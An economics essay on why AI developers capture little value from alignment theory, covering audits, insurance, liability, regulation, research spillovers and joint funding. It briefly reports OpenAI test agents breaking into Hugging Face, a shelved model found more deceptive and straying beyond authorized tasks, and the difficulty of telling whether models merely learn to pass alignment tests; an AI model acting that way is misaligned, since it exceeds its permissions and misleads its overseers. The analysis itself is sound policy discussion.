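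Careful developers could break even if customers believed that at least five-eighths of developers were careful, since the average model would then be worth at least $85. But any one of them could save $30 per customer by testing less, without affecting the price. The problem is worse than in the used-car market because AI developers choose how much to test, whereas dealers can't change how good a car was when they bought it.

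Akerlof suggested remedies including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brand names work well for failures that customers notice, because a business can switch chatbots if the one it uses keeps giving bad advice. But they work badly for rare disasters, because a model with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would most likely go decades without causing one.

### What outside reviewers can check

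A developer could let an independent expert examine its evidence in private and publish only the verdict. Customers would learn whether the model was safe without rivals learning how the developer had made it safe. This would also ease Arrow's paradox, in which sellers of information give it away by proving its worth.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried this with Anthropic. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, claiming among other things that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior was "very unlikely". It supported this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it had trained the new models, and an assessment of their behavior.

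Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who paid extra for Anthropic's alignment research would therefore have paid for a benefit that expert reviewers with private access could not confirm.

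The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report, so deeper access might have settled more. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in it that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

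Those redactions show how protecting research from rivals can make safety harder to sell. More persuasive evidence may also be more useful to competitors, so customers have to trust METR's assessment. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment tests.

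Theory could help most here, because an auditor could run a proof checker in private and publish only the specification. Until researchers can prove a precisely defined safety property of a model, auditors can only report experts' judgment.

Confidential audits exist, but they are voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

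### Harm to people who are not customers

Even with perfect audits, developers would not be paid for all of the value of safety. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The victims did not buy the tools and have no say in their price.

Customers would also pay very little extra to reduce the risk of the disasters that worry alignment theorists, because each customer bears only a tiny fraction of that risk. Anthropic warned investors about such disasters in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, which said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

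Shareholders could still choose to pay for safety, but the money they gave up would not be a return on research. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

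### Insurance and lawsuits

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developer owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $200 billion. A precaution that halves the risk saves society an average of $500 million a year. The developer saves only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, the developer won't take it.

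Requiring developers to buy insurance could narrow that gap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, analyzes when insurers make their policyholders safer. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers counter this by charging risky policyholders more, inspecting them, leaving them to pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover those who don't take precautions. Insurance reduces harm overall when these measures prevent more harm than the carelessness causes. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since market pressure already encourages companies to protect their own customers.

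Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that the developers own together. Such an insurer might pay for theory, because if it covered every major developer, it would gain from all of them using a theorem, while any one developer would gain only from its own use. But it could lower a premium only if it could estimate how much the theorem reduced the risk, and there are no past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate. It also could not cover the whole loss in the example, since the world's reinsurers together held less than $1 trillion in capital in 2025.

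Trout does not expect developers to set up such a scheme unless the law requires it. Insurance on sale today covers smaller losses. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has sold policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when a chatbot performs worse than expected. Other insurers are withdrawing. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. Neither kind of policy gives a developer much reason to study systems that do not exist yet.

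In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, developers will have to count harm to outsiders as a cost. But the obvious lessons of the attack are to isolate and monitor test agents, which takes engineering more than theory. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that courts can easily trace AI harms to particular design choices or divide the blame among the companies involved.

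Liability also gives developers more reason to use a known precaution than to discover a new one. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owners responsible even though most tugs didn't carry such radios. If a published theorem led to a cheap way of checking models, a court might similarly blame a developer that ignored it. Every developer would then have a reason to use the method, but its discoverer would gain no more from the ruling than anyone else, and a developer might even prefer that nobody discover it.

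### Permission to sell

A regulator that required good evidence of safety before a model could go on the market would give developers a much stronger reason to produce that evidence. Aviation has come closest to rewarding proofs in this way. Since 2011 its software standards have let manufacturers use formal verification in place of some tests, and Airbus had already used proofs for part of the software on its A380. The proofs reduced testing on an aircraft that Airbus could not have sold without certification.

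Aviation regulators can require evidence that flight software is safe because engineers can specify what the software should do, and the industry has numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behavior. A law could therefore require proofs about the software around a model, but nobody could yet satisfy a law that required proof of alignment.

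In China, a company must already register a public chatbot with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launching it, which is similar to licensing. The assessment focuses on illegal and politically sensitive content, so it encourages developers to filter their models' output but gives them little reason to study how models form goals.

Western laws mostly require disclosure and risk management. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and restrict a model's sale. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

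In the United States, federal rules are still under discussion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, is not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Developers that invest in theory now must therefore guess what evidence regulators will eventually accept. A regulator that accepted ordinary testing would give them no return on a proof.

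## Whether weak capture means too little research

A developer can usually keep only part of what a safety theorem is worth, and customers, insurers and regulators do not yet make up the difference. The standard conclusion is that AI companies do too little alignment theory. Trout, for example, lists spillovers and high upfront costs among the reasons to expect too little safety research. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

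1. A developer cannot keep a theoretical result to itself.
2. Firms pay for research only up to the value they can keep.
3. Nobody else pays for the rest.
4. Therefore society gets too little alignment theory.

A developer can't keep a result's statement and proof exclusive, because no patent covers them and any departing researcher can remember them. It can mostly keep the software, the know-how and the application to its own model exclusive. A rival that has the theorem can build its own versions of these, but that takes time and money, and it doesn't stop the first developer's monitor from working on the first developer's model.

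A developer keeps much of the return on applying a theorem but loses most of the return on discovering it. Because it can apply theorems that others discover, weak capture is a reason to expect too little discovery, even if every company makes good use of published theorems.

### What a firm gains without exclusivity

The claim that firms fund research only up to what they capture is true only if "capture" includes every benefit to the firm, not just the profit from having something that rivals lack.

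In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If a month's delay costs a developer $50 million in profit, a method that cut the chance of such a delay by 20 percentage points would be worth $10 million to that developer. The method would be worth somewhat less if rivals used it to release their own models sooner, but the developer would get most of the benefit even without keeping it secret.

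Knowing how to avoid the delay benefits OpenAI only because it ran the tests and acted on them, so a developer that would have released the model anyway would gain nothing from that knowledge. The benefit is also largest for faults that appear before release. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A theorem about agents far more capable than today's would probably not have led to an earlier release.

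Letting researchers publish can also lower a company's wage bill. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, considered two reasons for a company to allow it. Researchers may enjoy publishing and accept lower pay. Publishing may also be a "ticket of admission" that gives the company earlier access to outside discoveries, in which case pay might rise. Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received and found that offers with more scientific freedom tended to come with lower pay.

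If 30 theorists would each take $200,000 a year less to work somewhere that lets them publish, secrecy costs their employer $6 million a year in extra pay. The pay cut researchers would accept varies a lot, though, and some who want jobs in industry would give up publishing without extra pay. The recent departures from Google DeepMind fit Stern's finding, though its stricter publication rules are only one possible cause.

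Some founders want their safety research to benefit other companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In its charter, quoted by Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, OpenAI promises to "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in building safe and beneficial AI. A company that means this does not see it as a loss when its research makes a rival's AI safer.

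Delaney and colleagues nevertheless left founders' values out of their analysis, because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research topics and thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes rose. In July 2026, outside reviewers grading AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, accused the companies of "moving the goalposts" on earlier safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is only indirect evidence about research budgets, since a company can weaken a pledge about releasing models and still pay for theory.

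### Whether firms cut research when rivals use it

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, matched 800,000 scientific papers by American companies from 1980 to 2015 with the patents that cite them. They treated citations in a company's own patents as evidence that it was using its science, and citations in rivals' patents as evidence of spillovers. Companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it.

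The March 2020 version of Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) also examines the stock market value of 3,807 manufacturers. A company was worth more if its own patents cited its science and less if rivals' patents did. At the average company, 0.63 citations from its own patents made up for one from a rival's, so a company could let rivals use its science and still gain if it used the science at least about two-thirds as much as they did. The ratio is rough, because each of the two estimates behind it has a standard error about half as large as the estimate itself.

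A promising field could lead both a company to publish more and its rivals to patent more, which would hide the harm from spillovers. The three economists therefore used differences in states' tax credits for research, which affect how much rivals patent but not how promising the science is. They still do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They also counted papers instead of money, so a company that kept doing research but stopped publishing it would look the same as one that cut its research.

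Cohen and Walsh (2000), in *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, used the Carnegie Mellon survey to compare 54 manufacturing industries. They measured spillovers by the percentage of managers who said that information from rivals had suggested new projects. Industries that could protect their innovations better spent a larger share of their sales on research, as Arrow would have expected. But industries with more information from rivals also spent more. This was the study's most reliable result, and it seems to point the other way.

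Of the three strategies for protecting innovations, secrecy reduced the flow of information most and encouraged spending least. Cohen and Walsh concluded that it was the worst of the three for society. Their study isn't conclusive, because it covered only 54 industries and relied on managers' impressions.

In *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers*, Levin and Reiss (1989) offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They separate how much of a rival's research reaches a company from how useful that research is to it. In their model, companies generally spend less on research when more of it reaches rivals, but they spend more when rivals' research is more useful to them, because it makes their own research more productive. Their estimates for American manufacturers help to explain why some industries with large spillovers still spend heavily on research.

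Every rival can read a published theorem, but only a company whose staff can understand it and adapt it to a real model can use it. This gives each developer a reason to employ some theorists. It supports having a small team that reads widely and tries things out, but it is a much weaker reason to fund years of original work on agent foundations, because nobody has to do that work to read the results.

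### What AI developers publish

Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking, honesty and removing dangerous knowledge | 10% |
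| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 3% |
| Model organisms (models with deliberately induced faults) | 1% |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% |

Human feedback is easy to copy, because the basic method has been public since 2017. Companies still worked on it more than on anything else, because it made their own products better. Formal proofs and the theory of interacting agents are not obviously easier to copy, yet the three companies together published only two papers on them. Weak capture can't explain that difference, but the benefit to a company's own products can, since human feedback improves a model this year and a theory of cooperation among agents does not.

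Interpretability fits this explanation less well. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic invested in it when it had little or no commercial value, which suggests that founders' aims do affect what gets funded.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products would push companies toward each subject. They expected little change for safety by design, the safety of interacting systems and model organisms, and thought these might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. The count would miss any such research that companies did but didn't publish.

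Later counts give similar results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability up to March 2025, and found that company research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. By 2026 it had found 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51, so the three companies together contributed to at most a tenth.

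*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the number of safety papers accepted at the three conferences rose from 26 to 744. If the percentages and these totals cover similar papers, agent foundations had four or five papers in each of the two years, so its output probably stayed flat while the total grew nearly thirtyfold. Conference counts also leave out blogs and reports, where much agent foundations work appears.

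Companies' safety teams have similar priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's teams and projects, which include interpretability, alignment evaluations, dangerous capability evaluations and oversight. Anthropic's include alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The Chinese developer Z.ai has a safety center with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety. None of these lists includes agent foundations or formal verification, although Anthropic's is incomplete.

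The trend is less clear. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified the three companies' publications by title and found that the share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The method counts a short blog post the same as a major paper, and Anthropic's share may have fallen because the company began to write more about its products.

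### Who else pays

Universities, charities and governments also pay for alignment research, but it is reasonable to ask whether they pay enough, and for the right subjects.

AI developers fund some outside research. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charities and agencies of several governments also support the fund. It awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with a limit of £1 million for each researcher or team. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of that total. Earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with charities. It has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

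OpenAI said it wanted to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". It also said that leading developers are especially well placed to do research that needs a lot of computing power, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Teece's account of complementary assets would predict this division of labor. A company does the work that depends on assets only it owns, and contributes modestly to theory that anyone could do and everyone could use. The grants could go to many kinds of alignment research, so only part of the money reaches theorists.

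The Alignment Project has varied backers, but philanthropic support for published safety research is concentrated. In the count of conference papers, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, while 10 credited the next philanthropic funder. This leaves the field exposed to one organization's change of mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

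Public funding can also make companies' own theory less necessary. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, finds that when some American companies began doing basic science in the 1920s and 1930s, they did it mainly in subjects where American universities lagged behind. Large companies in concentrated industries were the most likely to take part. By the same reasoning, a company may do little theory today because universities already do it well. That is plausible for interpretability, which many university groups study, but much less plausible for agent foundations, because few universities have anyone working on it.

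### What "too little" would mean

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the missing research were worth its cost. Few people work on agent foundations, but that could be because it is unlikely to help. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 because simpler probes worked better, and a perfect patent on the autoencoders would not have changed that.

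Developers can also do too much research. Part of what an inventor earns from a lead comes from taking rivals' customers, which benefits the inventor but not the industry as a whole. Suppose a result costs $30 million and saves each of five developers $5 million, so that together they lose $5 million. A developer that expects a 13-month lead, worth $2 million a month in customers taken from rivals, would still pay for the result, because it would gain $31 million in total.

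Society probably gets too little alignment theory for a better reason. The theory that developers benefit least from using today concerns systems that could do the most harm to people who aren't any developer's customers. Developers have little reason to fund this theory, and stronger patents or longer secrecy would barely change that. If the theory has a reasonable chance of working, the remedy is funding that doesn't require a financial return.

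### One result, five developers

The conflict between keeping a result and spreading it is sharpest for theory with moderate own-use benefit. Suppose a result costs $30 million to discover and saves each of five developers $10 million once they have it. While the inventor alone has it, the inventor also earns an extra $2 million a month, all of it at its rivals' expense. Its profit depends on the length of its lead:

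| Lead | Own saving | Earned from the lead | Cost | Inventor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $0 | $30m | −$20m |
| 4 months | $10m | $8m | $30m | −$12m |
| 10 months | $10m | $20m | $30m | $0 |
| 12 months | $10m | $24m | $30m | $4m |

The five developers together would save $50 million, for a net gain of $20 million. But with a four-month lead, which is about how long the best open-weight models lag behind, the inventor would lose $12 million. A company that cared only about profit would not start unless it expected a lead of more than ten months.

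With a four-month lead, the inventor would profit from the research if AI systems cut the cost of discovery below $18 million. At the current cost, it would break even if it cared enough about the other four to value each dollar of their combined $40 million in savings at 30 cents, and so counted another $12 million in benefits.

A 12-month lead earns the inventor a profit of $4 million but leaves four rivals without the result for a year. Suppose each developer without it has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs outsiders $20 billion, and the result halves that chance. The year's delay then costs the public an expected $10 million per rival, or $40 million in total, which is ten times the inventor's profit.

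Without the lead, though, the inventor might never have done the research, and the public would bear a cost of $50 million a year until someone else found the result. A year's exclusivity is worthwhile for the public if nothing else would produce the theorem, but not if a grant would.

A rival's accident can also hurt the inventor. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives the inventor a reason to share. But withholding for a year earns the inventor $24 million and adds 1 in 500 to the combined chance of an accident at its four rivals. An inventor that cared only about profit would therefore share immediately only if such an accident would cost it more than $12 billion.

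### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959 Volvo introduced a seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, that held both the chest and the hips. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free. The US road safety agency estimates that such belts reduce a front-seat car occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45 percent. Volvo made a small share of the world's cars, so keeping the belt to itself would have left most drivers without it.

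Volvo gave up less than it seems by sharing Bohlin's design. Two Americans had patented another three-point belt in 1955, so rivals might have found a way around Bohlin's patent. Many drivers also left their belts undone until the law required them, starting with the Australian state of Victoria in 1970, so an exclusive belt might not have sold many cars. And Volvo had already paid to develop the belt by the time it shared the design. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can afford to spread a safety invention, but weak evidence that it would pay to develop an expensive one that it knew it would give away.

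Volvo did get a lasting reputation for safety in return. An AI developer can earn the same kind of credit for a theorem only by publishing it.

### Joint research and antitrust law

The five developers could instead share the cost. Each would pay $6 million and save $10 million, for a profit of $4 million, the same as the inventor would earn from a year's exclusivity. Nobody would have to wait for the protection.

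But a developer that refuses to pay can still use the published result and gain the full $10 million. If one drops out, the plan can still work, because the other four pay $7.5 million each for a net gain of $2.5 million. If two drop out, the other three only break even, so the plan would probably fail.

The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin studied this kind of cooperation in 1988. In their model, two competing firms that choose their research budgets jointly do more research than they would separately if more than half of the benefit of each firm's research spills over to the other, and less if less than half does. Nearly all the benefit of a published theorem spills over, so theory is a good candidate for joint funding, and a better one than software or know-how.

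Felstead lists several ways for AI developers to work together, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging alignment methods, pooling computing power, agreeing on standards and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information.

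Felstead worries that fear of antitrust law may discourage cooperation even where it is clearly beneficial. Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or agree to restrict what they sell, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can also draw scrutiny. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Until that year, the government had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which recognized that it can benefit consumers. Felstead proposes new guidance and legislation to protect safety work.

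The risk varies widely among his examples. An agreement to pause development is the most exposed because it restricts what companies sell. Jointly funded theory is among the least exposed, because a theorem about when an explanation of a network is correct contains nothing about prices, customers or release dates. American antitrust law has also been lenient toward joint research since 1984. Courts must weigh its benefits against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and companies that notify the government of a joint project face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit.

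Regulators still have reason to be careful. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to keep any of them from installing the equipment before the others. The companies had agreed to share their pollution-control patents for free, much as Volvo had shared its seat belt patent. They settled the case that year without a trial.

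Free sharing removed the reward for being first, and the government alleged that the carmakers used it to avoid competing at all. AI developers could avoid this by sharing only the theory, publishing it immediately and making no agreement about when or how to use it. Each could then still gain a lead by being the first to apply a theorem to its own models.
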